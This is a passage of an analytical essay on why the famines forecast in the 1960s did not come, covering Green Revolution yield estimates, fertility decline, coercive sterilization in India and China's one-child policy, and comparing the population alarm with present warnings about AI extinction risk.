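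The seeds mattered more over the next few years. Between 1964–65 and 1970–71, the two years in the table with the best weather, India's harvest grew by 19 million tons, and about 60% of the increase was wheat. India's population was growing by about 11 million people a year, which raised the need for grain by about 2.1 million tons a year, or 12.5 million over the six years. Food production per person rose, but without the extra wheat the harvest would have grown by only 7.5 million tons, too little to keep up with population growth.

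The missing 5 million tons would have been a serious problem, but India had imported about twice that much grain in 1966. By this calculation, India without the new wheat would still have been poor and dependent on imports in 1971, but hundreds of millions of people would not have starved. The calculation probably overstates the effect of the seeds, because some farmers planted wheat instead of barley or lentils, and new wells also raised yields.

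### Estimates of a world without the new crops

The effect of the new varieties grew over time, so a few years of Indian harvests cannot show how large it later became. Economists have tried to estimate the effect by comparing the actual world with one in which the varieties never existed.

Evenson and Gollin, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, an article in the journal Science in 2003, summarized the best-known attempt, on which they had reported at length in 2001. It covered 11 food crops, for which breeders had produced more than 8,000 varieties. The calculation had three steps:

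1. Estimate how much of each crop's land farmers had switched to the new varieties, by region and decade.
2. Multiply this by the extra yield from switching. Evenson explains that this figure came from field experiments, studies of particular countries and international statistics, which broadly agreed.
3. Subtract the gains from a computer model of world farming and trade, and let the model find the new prices and harvests.

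In the imaginary world of 1999, food crops cost 35% to 66% more. The malnutrition rate among young children in developing countries is 6 to 8 percentage points higher, or 32 to 42 million more children, and in South Asia it is 12 to 15 points higher. The damage is limited because high prices lead farmers in rich countries to plant more, and poor countries import part of what they fail to grow.

Without the new crop varieties, people in developing countries would have had about 11% to 13% fewer calories, according to *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that their average supply rose from about 2,050 calories a day in the mid-1960s to 2,680 in the late 1990s. Taking 12% off the later figure leaves about 2,360, still well above the level of the 1960s. If that is right, the new varieties spared a great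 many people from hunger, but food per person would have increased without them. However, an average shows little about the poorest, who would have suffered most from the higher food prices expected without the new varieties.

Gollin and colleagues used a different method and found a much larger effect. In 90 developing countries, they compared crops for which breeders released better varieties at different times. Better varieties of wheat, rice and corn came in the mid-1960s, and those of most other crops came more than a decade later. If a country's wheat yields rose after 1965 and its lentil yields did not, the weather and the government's farm policy are unlikely explanations, because both crops had the same weather and government. Before the release dates, the yields of the two groups of crops had followed the same trend.

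The economists then used what each country was growing in the early 1960s to predict how much it would gain. For example, if wheat made up half of a country's harvest and the new varieties doubled wheat yields, while the other half did not change, the country's average yield would be

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

times as high. Finally, they checked whether countries with larger predicted gains later grew richer or had fewer children.

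"Two Blades of Grass" estimates that the new varieties had raised yields by 44% by 2010, before counting any shift of land and workers to the improved crops. Counting those shifts, yields in 2010 would have been 49% lower without the Green Revolution. These figures imply that yields would have risen by only about 50% between 1964 and 2010, while the population of developing countries nearly tripled. Farmers would have had to clear much more land, or poor countries would have needed enormous imports. This outcome is much closer to what Malthus feared than the one estimated in the first study.

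Gollin and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume the Green Revolution never happened, since other breeders would eventually have produced similar crops. They prefer to consider a ten-year delay, which they estimate would have reduced income per person in developing countries by 17% in 2010.

The second explanation, that new crop varieties prevented famine in the 1970s, fits the timing poorly. Gollin and colleagues find that a crop's yield was on average only 9% higher ten years after its first new variety came out, but 75% higher after forty years. Farmers adopted the varieties gradually, and breeders kept improving them. Wheat yields in India and Pakistan rose sooner, but in most of the developing world the new varieties had raised yields little by 1975, the year for which the Paddocks forecast famine.

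The larger estimates warrant caution. The countries with the biggest predicted gains were mostly rice growers in Asia. Some of these, such as South Korea and Thailand, later grew rich for reasons that had little to do with rice. The study adjusts for how fast countries were growing before 1965, but not for everything governments did differently afterward.

A newer model also gives much smaller effects. *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions* (Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues, 2025) divided the world into squares about 27 kilometers across and estimated farming in each with and without the improved varieties. In the model, the varieties lowered world crop prices by only 1.7% and added 226 million tons to the harvest by 2015. For comparison, the world's wheat harvest alone was 808 million tons in 2022, according to *Advances in genome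 editing in plants within an evolving regulatory landscape*. Such results depend heavily on how readily farmers are assumed to plant more when prices rise. Estimates of the price effect range from under 2% to 66%, so nobody should be confident about how much hunger the new crops prevented.

*The Role of Vegetable Genetic Resources in Nutrition Security and Vegetable Breeding* gives the increase in yields in developing countries from 1960 to 2000 and an estimate of the yearly gain due to breeding alone. Comparing the two helps estimate how much of the increase came from breeding.

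| Crop | Rise in yield, 1960–2000 | Growth per year | Growth per year from breeding | Share from breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 208% | 2.9% | 1.0% | about 35% |
| Rice | 109% | 1.9% | 0.8% | about 43% |
| Corn | 157% | 2.4% | 0.7% | about 29% |

The rest came mainly from fertilizer, irrigation and better farming. These shares understate the importance of the seeds, because farmers growing tall wheat could not have used nearly as much fertilizer.

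Other critics object to the Green Revolution's side effects. According to *Generating toxic landscapes*, large farmers in India gained most because they could afford fertilizer and wells. Evenson and Gollin found that some farmers in less favorable areas became worse off, because crop prices fell and their yields did not rise. *Hidden Hunger in the Age of Abundance* reports that the new wheat and rice contain less of some vitamins and minerals. These harms are real, but they don't affect whether the crops prevented hunger. According to Mantell (2003), Evenson and Gollin answered that it was unclear what else would have fed so many more people with less environmental damage.

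Groundwater depletion matters more to the famine forecasts. *Expected increase in staple crop imports in water-scarce countries in 2050* reports that irrigation has depleted groundwater in many districts of Punjab and Haryana, two of India's main wheat and rice states. Neo-Malthusians can fairly argue that part of the extra harvest used up water that future harvests will need. That is a reason to worry about India's next fifty years, but it does not make the forecasts of famine in the 1970s correct.

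### Why families became smaller

The forecasters also argued that birth rates would stay high. The UN estimates that women worldwide had an average of about five children in the late 1960s and have fewer than 2.3 today. The table shows what would have happened if the population had kept growing at 2.1% a year after 1970.

| Year | Population at 2.1% growth | Actual population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
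| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 4.4 billion | 2% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 10% |
| 2024 | 11.4 billion | 8.2 billion | 28% |

Smaller families therefore did almost nothing to prevent famine in the 1970s. They mattered a great deal later, and researchers still argue over how much family planning programs, which were funded partly because of the population warnings, helped to reduce family size.

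The best experiment took place in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. In 1977 a health research center began sending women door to door in about half of 141 villages to offer contraceptives and health care for mothers and children. The other villages had only the ordinary government services. Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz found in 2007 that by 1982 births had fallen about 15% further in the visited villages, and that the gap lasted until 1996.

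A 15% cut takes a woman from six children to about five, while Bangladeshi women now have about two. On this evidence, even a very thorough program explains roughly a quarter of the fall. But the experiment measured only what the visits added to the government's services, so the full effect of family planning could have been larger. The researchers also did not assign the villages at random, though births had been similar in both groups before the experiment.

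The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that family planning programs made little difference because couples mostly have the number of children they want. He compared surveys from many countries and found that differences in how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in how many they had. Because mothers of six may be reluctant to say they wanted only three, Pritchett also used questions about whether women wanted another child, which are less open to this problem, and got much the same result. He thought the visits in Matlab had worked, but that few governments could afford them nationwide.

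Pritchett's figure describes differences between countries, not changes over time. Suppose women in one country go from having six children and wanting 4.2 to having three and wanting 2.8. They have 3 fewer children but want only 1.4 fewer, so wanting fewer children explains less than half of the decline. The demographer John Casterline found a similar pattern in 44 countries, where the median share was 46%. The rest of the decline is a fall in unwanted births, which better access to contraception could explain.

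Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro, also economists, go further in *Population Control Policies and Fertility Convergence* (2017). They argue that the programs' posters, radio broadcasts and other publicity for small families changed how many children people wanted. Their best evidence is that most countries have ended up with just over two children per woman despite very different levels of income, schooling and urbanization. If economic development alone had caused the decline in fertility, the poorer countries should have lagged further behind.

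Brazil is a problem for this argument. Brazilian women had about six children each in the early 1960s and about 2.5 in the mid-1990s, although the government had no national program to reduce births. Countries with strong programs may also have been the ones where people were ready for smaller families. Still, the shift to small families in poor countries is hard to explain without some role for modern contraception and the spread of ideas about family size. *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* credits worry about food with prompting Iran's voluntary program of the 1990s, one of the most effective anywhere.

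More food may have led to fewer births, the opposite of what Malthus expected. Gollin and colleagues estimate that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because it would have left families poorer. This estimate is less certain than the one for yields, because the effect was strongest in rice-growing countries, and several of those also ran active family planning programs in the same decades.

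### Whether the warnings prevented the famines

The third explanation holds only if a warning led people to act early enough to change the outcome. Ehrlich's book came too late for the harvests that mattered most. It came out in May 1968, but Indian farmers had sown that year's record wheat crop in late 1967, using varieties that their government had released in 1965.

Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now," so a crash program that prevented those deaths would have proved his forecast wrong.

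Older fears are much more likely to have prompted the crop research. Gollin and colleagues say that both humanitarian and Cold War motives drove the early work, and that it focused on countries that seemed at risk of famine and political crisis. Donors worried that hungry peasants in Asia and Latin America would turn to communism. Baldos and colleagues say more directly that concern over growing populations and scarce land led donors to set up the international research centers in the 1960s.

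The Mexican program is harder to credit to the neo-Malthusians, because it began five years before Vogt and Osborn published their best-sellers. But by 1960, when the Ford and Rockefeller foundations backed the rice institute, they were also funding research on population growth. People in those foundations believed that food might run out, and they put money into preventing that.

The drought also pushed India's government to act. In 1966 it bought 18,000 tons of wheat seed from Mexico, a huge order for the time. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* recounts that President Johnson made grain shipments to India conditional on a faster family planning campaign. American officials were also pressing India to spend more on farming. Fear of famine plainly played a part, but it came from two failed harvests and would have existed without any forecast of famine in 1975.

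The alarm of the late 1960s may deserve some credit for later harvests. In 1971 Robert McNamara, the World Bank president who compared population growth to nuclear war, helped found a permanent group of donors for the crop research centers. Evenson and Gollin find that crop breeding added most to harvests in the 1980s, so the money raised at the height of the alarm was probably well spent. *Population decline* credits *The Population Bomb* with inspiring a generation of biologists to study how to control human fertility. None of this came soon enough to prevent a famine in the 1970s. *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* is also right that Borlaug and his colleagues knew food was a problem without Ehrlich telling them.

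### What an informed person could have known in 1967

Anyone who followed farming news in 1967 could have known that wheat yields in Mexico had been rising since the 1950s, that India was growing the same kind of wheat, and that the rice variety IR8 had been released the year before. Schultz had predicted that poor farmers would adopt new methods that were profitable. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties and still predicted famine.

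He also had real reasons for doubt. New crop varieties often fail outside the region where breeders developed them. Evenson and Gollin point out that hybrid corn took about 20 years to spread from Iowa to Alabama, because breeders had to develop new hybrids for Alabama's conditions. When breeders introduced improved Asian and Latin American crops to Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, farmers there hardly used them. Borlaug's wheat, which he had bred at two Mexican sites with very different climates and day lengths, was unusual because it turned out to grow well across a large part of the world.

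Ehrlich was also partly right to fear pests. Many of the first new rice varieties were vulnerable to insects and disease. Evenson and Gollin report that in India these varieties would have spread to only about 35% of the suitable rice land if breeders had developed no others. Breeders added resistance in later varieties, and the share planted with new varieties passed 80%.

Louis Bean's forecast was pessimistic but careful, and it held up fairly well. He put the odds at two to one on harvests of 88 to 96 million tons, which left a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The 1968–69 harvest was inside his range at 94 million tons, but the next two exceeded it, at 99.5 and 108.4 million, because he had underestimated the new wheat.

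An informed person in 1967 could not have been sure how good the 1971 harvest would be. But they should have expected the rains to return, since India had rarely had two such bad monsoons in a row, and thought it quite possible that the seeds would work. It was therefore reasonable to fear serious hunger in India, but not to forecast mass famine as a certainty.

### How much each explanation accounts for

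India's harvest grew by 36 million tons from 1965–66, a drought year, to 1970–71. Dividing that increase among its causes shows roughly why the predicted famine did not come.

| Part of the increase | Million tons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the harvest of 1964–65 | 17.0 | 47% |
| Wheat beyond the 1964–65 level | 11.6 | 32% |
| Other grain beyond the 1964–65 level | 7.5 | 21% |

The first and last rows, which reflect the weather and ordinary improvements in farming, add up to about two-thirds. The forecasters should have allowed for both, so these rows support the explanation that their reasoning was bad. The new wheat accounts for at most a third. The new crops had spread less in Africa and much of Latin America by then, so the bad-reasoning explanation is probably even stronger there.

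The relative importance of new crop varieties and slower population growth changed over the rest of the century. Evenson and Gollin estimate that people in developing countries would have had about 12% less food in 1999 without the new varieties. Slower population growth meant about 10% fewer people to feed in 2000, so by this estimate the two mattered about equally. If Gollin and colleagues are closer to the truth, the new varieties mattered several times more, and a forecast of severe food shortages by 2000 or 2010 would have been reasonable for a world without those varieties.

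Ehrlich's warning did essentially nothing to prevent famine in the 1970s, though it may have contributed a little to the smaller families that came later. Earlier, calmer fears of hunger were a good part of the reason the new crops were developed, though nobody can put a percentage on it. The people who acted on those fears thought famine was likely unless harvests improved, so they paid breeders to develop better crops.

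## What governments did about the warnings, and whether it was reasonable

Fear of hunger led donors to pay for better crops, but it also led governments to limit births, sometimes by force. Doctors in India sterilized more than ten million people during two years when the government had suspended democracy. China restricted most families to one child for 35 years. Critics often blame Paul Ehrlich for both policies, although both governments had birth control programs before his book *The Population Bomb* appeared.

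### Johnson's food aid to India

When the monsoon failed in 1965, India depended on American grain. President Johnson stopped making long-term agreements and released the grain a little at a time, a policy known as the "short tether." According to The Globalist, he told his agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, to get India to commit to developing its farming quickly.

Johnson also wanted fewer births. In a message on world hunger published by The American Presidency Project, he said countries short of food "must put more of their resources into voluntary family planning programs." Mytheli Sreenivas's history *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* reports that by 1966 he insisted on tying food aid to population control. India's health minister, Sushila Nayar, said asking for aid was "very humiliating" and that Indians had a duty to have fewer children so the country could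 do without it.

In private, Johnson seems to have cared more about other things than about birth control. In a February 1966 recording, transcribed in the Miller Center's *No “One-Way Deal”*, he wanted conditions on aid partly because India had criticized his war in Vietnam. That November he complained to Freeman that India was slow to invest in farming and fertilizer, that American grain stocks were low, and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi kept attacking him. The passages printed in the Office of the Historian's *389. Editorial Note* don't mention birth control.

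Johnson used food aid to press India to lower its birth rate, but farming and foreign policy mattered at least as much to him. He did this two years before Ehrlich's book came out, so Scott Alexander's essay *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* gets the order of events wrong when it calls Johnson one of Ehrlich's supporters.

### India's program before the Emergency

In 1965 India began a mass campaign to fit women with intrauterine devices (IUDs). The Population Council supplied a million unsterilized devices, with one inserter for every twenty. At a conference the Council sponsored in 1962, one doctor had suggested that "perhaps the individual patient is expendable in the general scheme of things." Many Indian women had pain or heavy bleeding and got little help, and from 1967 they refused the device in large numbers. Sreenivas shows that women had better reasons for refusing than the rumors Ehrlich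 had blamed for the program's troubles.

The government then started paying for results. Some Indian states already did this, and consultants from the Ford Foundation, the United Nations and the World Bank recommended it. From October 1966 the government gave states 11 rupees for each IUD, to divide among the patient, the medical staff and the "motivator" who brought her in. Sterilization paid more. At mass vasectomy camps in the early 1970s men received 70 to 150 rupees, when most of them earned less than 100 a month. More men came when harvests were poor, and far fewer came after the government cut the payments. No law forced these men to have the surgery, but many of them would have gone hungry without the money.

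Foreign donors never paid for more than a tenth of India's health budget, though their advice had more influence than their money. In an extract published by the Indian History Collective, the historian Gyan Prakash says that coercion in India's program predated the Emergency, and that the effort to limit the size of Indian families began as an international project.

### The sterilization drive of 1975 to 1977

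In June 1975 a court found Indira Gandhi guilty of malpractice in her last election. She declared a state of emergency, censored the press and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took charge of population control and set sterilization quotas for the states.

Karan Singh, India's health minister, had told the world's governments at Bucharest that development was the best contraceptive. In April 1976 he announced a new population policy that raised the payments for sterilization and allowed states to make it compulsory. Maharashtra approved a measure to sterilize couples with three or more children, but the Emergency ended before the national government had cleared it.

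Most of the coercion therefore happened without a compulsory sterilization law. Government employees could lose pay and promotion unless they were sterilized or found other people who would be. People needed a sterilization certificate to get food rations or medical care, or to get a plot of land after officials had demolished their homes. One Delhi teacher announced that pupils would fail their exams unless their parents handed over certificates. People with money bought certificates from middlemen, so those sterilized were mainly slum dwellers and landless laborers. According to an account that Alexander quotes, police also picked up poor people at railway stations and bus stops, regardless of age or marital status.

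The government's figures, as Sreenivas gives them, show how sudden the increase was.

| Year | Sterilizations in India |
|---|---|
| 1956 | 7,000 |
| 1964 | nearly 270,000 |
| 1967–68 | 1.8 million |
| 1975–76 | 2.6 million |
| 1976–77 | 8.2 million |
| 1977–78 | under 1 million |

Alexander's figure of about eight million sterilizations over two years is too low, since the two Emergency years add up to 10.8 million. The target for 1976–77 was 4.3 million, according to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University. In September 1976, doctors sterilized 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. Two average years would have come to 3.4 million, so the drive added roughly 7.4 million. Nobody knows how many of the people sterilized consented. Alexander thinks "plausibly well below half" of the sterilizations were voluntary.

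He also writes that the World Bank, under Robert McNamara, made its help during the Emergency conditional on more sterilizations. But the passage he quotes next describes quotas and penalties inside India and does not mention the Bank. Sreenivas's evidence supports a weaker charge, that the Bank's consultants had helped promote the system of payments ten years earlier.

In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, Williams concludes from the archive of the official inquiry into the Emergency that sterilization became so important to the government because officials saw it as a technical fix for poverty. Famine was no longer the pressing reason. The drive peaked about eight years after India's record wheat crop of 1968, when the new seeds were producing some of their largest gains.

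Indian voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and her party lost most heavily in the states where the sterilization drive had been harshest. But she was back in power by 1980, and the program continued, with women undergoing more than 80% of the operations. The Washington Post judged in 1977 that the drive had hardly lowered the birth rate and had probably set back family planning in India by a generation. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) links the drive to lower vaccination as well. If that is right, the drive also harmed children by making their parents distrust government doctors.

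### China's one-child policy

China began forcing couples to have fewer children well before the one-child policy. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong describe the 1970s campaign, whose slogan was "later, longer, fewer." Couples had to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local officials recorded women's menstrual cycles to detect unauthorized pregnancies early. They harassed women into abortions and threatened to deny the child, if born, the registration needed for schooling and ration coupons.

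Births in China fell very fast in the 1970s. White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*, puts the average in the cities at 3.3 children per woman in 1970 and about 1.5 in 1978. In the countryside it fell from about six to three. The leadership still decided that the population had to stay below 1.2 billion in 2000 for China to meet its economic goals, and in September 1980 it defended the one-child limit in an open letter to Communist Party members. Some villages forced women to go to the clinic. In 1983 doctors performed about four times as many tubal ligations as in earlier years. From 1984 rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second, and the one-child limit ended for everyone on January 1, 2016.

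The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the best-known case that Western alarm about population helped cause China's one-child policy. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), she traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she follows them through Song Jian, a leading missile scientist who adapted for China the work of the Club of Rome, the sponsor of *The Limits to Growth*. She argues that between 1978 and 1980 Song convinced China's leaders that limiting nearly every couple to one child was their only option. She told Marketplace (2010) that he had no reliable population data and had "treated people like missiles." Liang Zhongtang objected in key meetings that many rural families found having just one child unthinkable, but Song prevailed.

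Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned that China was on course for 4.26 billion people by 2080. China had just under a billion in 1980, so their figure requires growth of

ln(4.26 / 0.98) / 100 ≈ 1.5% a year

for a whole century. China's population had grown at about that rate in 1975. But women were having roughly half as many children as in 1970, and growth was bound to slow further as smaller generations reached adulthood. The forecast was a poor reason for a new and harsher limit.

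Other scholars doubt that Song mattered so much. Wang, Cai and Gu (2013) wrote in *Population, Policy, and Politics* that the idea "came from leaders within the Party, not from scientists" (quoted in Wikipedia, *One-child policy*). According to the same Wikipedia article, Liang, who was present at some of the discussions, also rejects Greenhalgh's account. The dates support their view. An opinion article in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) says that Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979 because she feared grain shortages, and that Song's forecast of 4.26 billion came the next year.

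The middle position in Whyte's *Modifying China's One-Child Policy* fits this evidence best. He thinks Song gave the leaders the scientific justification they were already looking for. In that case, Song's figures may have made the policy stricter and harder to oppose without starting it. Either way, the Western influence came mainly through the Club of Rome, and there is little sign that Ehrlich contributed.

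Chinese officials claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births, a figure that assumes births would have kept following the trend of 1950 to 1970. Whyte, Wang and Cai reject the figure because as much as three-quarters of the fall in births per woman since 1970 came before the policy began, and they credit economic growth with most of the rest. The earlier fall shows that the one-child limit added little, but not what a voluntary program could have achieved in China, because the campaign of the 1970s was coercive too. *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) argues that the government should have dropped the policy at least ten years sooner, and puts some of the blame on academics who misinformed the government.

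### What Ehrlich urged and what he caused

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Ehrlich supported a proposal for the compulsory sterilization of every Indian man with three or more children. He thought the United States should have offered helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to train local staff. He called this "coercion in a good cause" and also defended making food aid conditional on population control.

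Alexander's conclusion that Ehrlich's ideas "led to several million forced sterilizations" is hard to support. India already had targets, payments and food aid with conditions attached by 1966. One of the main advocates of sterilizing the poor was R. A. Gopalaswami, an Indian official who had called for a national population policy in 1951. The sudden rise in sterilizations in 1976 followed from Indira Gandhi's emergency powers and her son's quotas. India would probably have done much the same without *The Population Bomb*.

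The wider movement to limit births bears more of the blame. Consultants from the Ford Foundation, one of the American funders whose role Merchant traces, helped introduce the payments that made poor people easy to pressure. The Los Angeles Times column, drawing on Smithsonian magazine, reports similar arrangements elsewhere, with health workers' pay in Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan depending on how many IUDs they inserted. The columnist blames Ehrlich for inspiring these programs, but paying by numbers was official policy in India before his book existed.

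Ehrlich is still responsible for what he recommended, even if nobody needed his advice. He could have been wrong to recommend a policy even if he didn't cause anyone to adopt it.

### The defense that Ehrlich did nothing wrong

*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* is partly a dialogue about eugenics. In its last footnote, a character called Coria argues that "in expectation, Paul Ehrlich did nothing wrong." Judging an act in expectation means weighing its possible results by how likely they seemed at the time, regardless of what happened later.

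Coria says Ehrlich had good reason to think a population explosion would end the world, because the trends pointed that way and few forecasters saw the Green Revolution coming. Coria thinks only mass sterilization could have averted such a disaster. Ehrlich also took his case to governments instead of acting alone, and governments may do things that would be crimes if a private person did them, such as confining people to their homes during an epidemic. Coria compares him to someone who hugs a friend and bursts an aneurysm he didn't know the friend had, which is a terrible result but doesn't make the hug wrong. Coria concludes that anyone who wants to do better than Ehrlich must do so "by being smarter, not by being more moral."

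Alexander condemns the sterilizations elsewhere in the essay, and he says he does not agree with Coria's final paragraph, where Coria claims that someone who lobbies for mass sterilization and someone who lobbies against it can both be good people, one of whom is less intelligent. But it bothers him that it is hard to describe a position between Coria's and the view that government should do almost nothing beyond protecting people from force and fraud.

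### A test of the defense

Suppose *p* is the chance of mass famine, *D* the number of people it would kill, *s* the share of those deaths a policy would prevent, and *H* the harm the policy does, measured as an equivalent number of deaths. On average the policy does more good than harm if

*p* × *s* × *D* > *H*

These figures are only an illustration. The famine would kill 200 million people. Forcibly sterilizing 40 million men would prevent 10% of the deaths. Twenty forced sterilizations count as much harm as one death, so *H* is 2 million. A voluntary program with the same budget would prevent 8% of the deaths and do no comparable harm.

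| Chance of famine | Forced sterilization, net lives saved | Voluntary program, lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.0 million | 14.4 million |
| 50% | 8.0 million | 8.0 million |
| 20% | 2.0 million | 3.2 million |
| 5% | −1.0 million | 0.8 million |

If the only alternative is to do nothing, force is worthwhile whenever the chance of famine is above 10%. If a voluntary program is available, the chance has to be above 50%, because the only added benefit of force is then the extra 2% of deaths it prevents. Ehrlich was far more than 50% sure, so on these figures Coria is right about him.

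But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten forced sterilizations are as bad as one death, instead of twenty, forced sterilization is never better than the voluntary program, even when famine is certain. The 10% figure is also much too high for the 1970s, since fewer births would hardly have reduced the need for food within the decade. If forced sterilization prevented 1% of the deaths, it would save an expected 1.8 million lives at a 90% chance of famine and do as much harm as 2 million deaths.

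Coria's claim that sterilization was "the only way" is the weakest part of the defense. Ehrlich thought that higher yields on existing farms were the most promising way to get more food. If there was a 90% chance of famine and seed, fertilizer and wells prevented 20% of the deaths, they would save an expected 36 million people without sterilizing anyone. Ehrlich also said it was too late for any program to prevent the famines of the 1970s.

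### Rights, irreversibility and overconfidence

Many people would reject the calculation because it treats forced surgery as a harm like any other. The men sterilized to meet the quotas were harmed so that other people might eat, and they had no real choice. Coria answers that a legitimate government may decide such things. But the Indian government had jailed its opponents and censored the press, and it lost power as soon as people could vote on what it had done. And Ehrlich was urging the American government to help sterilize people who had no vote in American elections.

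Coria's comparison with quarantine also leaves out that quarantines end. A government can release people it wrongly locked in their homes, and one that wrongly hands out contraceptives has wasted some money, but few sterilized men could have hoped to become fathers again. The case for waiting is strong when a mistake is permanent and better information is coming. India's wheat harvest nearly doubled between 1965 and 1971, five years before the sterilization drive peaked, so the officials who ran the camps in 1976 had much less excuse than Ehrlich did in 1968.

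The calculation also assumes that the forecaster's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose forecasts of disaster made with 90% confidence come true only 30% of the time. A careful government should then use 30%, and the voluntary program comes out ahead, 4.8 million lives to 4.0 million. Overconfidence matters more for force than for milder policies, because only force needs a high chance of disaster to justify it. Another character, Beroe, tells Coria, "You could justify anything with that!" Beroe is right if the people proposing a policy also choose the probability.

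Ehrlich's later statements weaken the defense further. The defense rests on what he did not know in 1968, but he kept his position after he learned it. In 2015 he said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today." He compared letting every woman have as many babies as she wants to letting people throw garbage into a neighbor's yard.

### Delayed medicines and a pause in AI

Skeptics conclude from this history that acting on a false alarm can do more harm than ignoring it. McKenzie, who connects Ehrlich with forced sterilization in India, applies this lesson to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In Pessimists Archive, he calls the letter "ethically ruinous," arguing that a pause would delay drugs that AI could help discover and that people would die waiting for them.

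That cost could be real. Suppose AI would lead to drugs that save 100,000 lives a year, and the halt delayed all of them by six months. It would cost 50,000 lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the halt would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

50,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. Supporters of a pause may find this reassuring, but it should also make them uneasy. When the disaster is large enough, even a slight chance of preventing it outweighs almost any cost, and nobody can measure a chance of six in a million. Ehrlich's reasoning had the same weakness.

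Supporters can better reply that the measures differ in kind. A halt in training restricts what a few companies may do with their computers. Tracking the sale of AI chips, which Yudkowsky wants, burdens manufacturers and buyers. Neither involves operating on anyone by force, and a government could end either one within weeks if the danger turned out to be imaginary, though it could not undo the deaths of patients in the meantime. This reply does not apply to the airstrikes on rogue data centers that Yudkowsky also proposed, which could kill people and might start a war.

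## Where the population alarm and the AI warnings are alike and where they differ

The strong form of the skeptics' argument works only if people agree about AI extinction risk for the same reasons people agreed about population in the 1960s. Comparing the two cases supports the skeptics on some points and the people who warn about AI on others.

### Insiders and outsiders

Ehrlich studied butterflies but made a famine forecast that depended on farming, whereas many of the people who warn about AI also build it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warned in September that AI systems could soon speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the results. The 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A reader of *The Population Bomb* would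 have done well to ask an agronomist about its forecast, but a reader who looks for experts on AI will find that some of them, like Hinton, are the ones giving the warnings.

This difference favors the people warning about AI, but only for the part of their argument that is about AI itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But he doubts that such people know much about the world beyond their technical field. He writes that he has never seen any of them give a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone.

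Ehrlich understood how populations grow, but his forecast also depended on how quickly Indian farmers would adopt new seed, which he knew less about. An AI researcher may similarly understand how training goes wrong but know little about pathogens or the command of nuclear weapons.

Researchers at RAND, an American institute that studies security, have examined that last step, considering nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they could not rule out extinction but found that each route required human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions.

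RAND's findings are partly about present conditions, while the warnings are about future systems much more capable than people. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that RAND thought AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of the safeguards in command systems, but that this could change if armed forces gave AI a role in their decisions. The comparison still helps the skeptics here, because the specialists on weapons and disease are calmer than the specialists on AI, much as the soil scientists of 1948 were calmer than Vogt.

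### Money and standing

Some skeptics distrust the AI labs' motives. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik discusses a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic tells investors that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity." He suggests that the company may have been prudent, may have been boasting about its product's power, or may have wanted to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday stories help the labs recruit.

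Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains more broadly that the industry has been allowed to decide what the debate is about and who counts as an expert, so journalists assume the people making the technology must know best. He points to a BBC interview in September in which the interviewer could only reply "Wow" when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable."

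Ball is right that building a machine does not make someone an authority on the end of the world. It is less clear whether the warnings are financially motivated. According to an MIT Technology Review analysis described in Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, companies do gain from making AI look powerful, but warning that their own product could be catastrophic is an odd way to sell it. Such warnings also invite regulation. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely.

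Ehrlich gained fame and book sales from his warnings, but that didn't make his figures for Indian harvests wrong. A motive is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it, so pointing out motives helps neither side much. Warnings about AI are harder to check than Ehrlich's were in 1968, because AI laboratories hold most of the evidence about their own systems, whereas India published its harvest figures.

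### Evidence about systems that do not exist yet

The population alarm combined a well-measured trend, population growth, with a guess about how much food farms could produce. The AI warnings are about systems that nobody has built, and for years they relied almost entirely on reasoning about what such systems would do. Skeptics could fairly say that even Ehrlich's warnings were based on better data.

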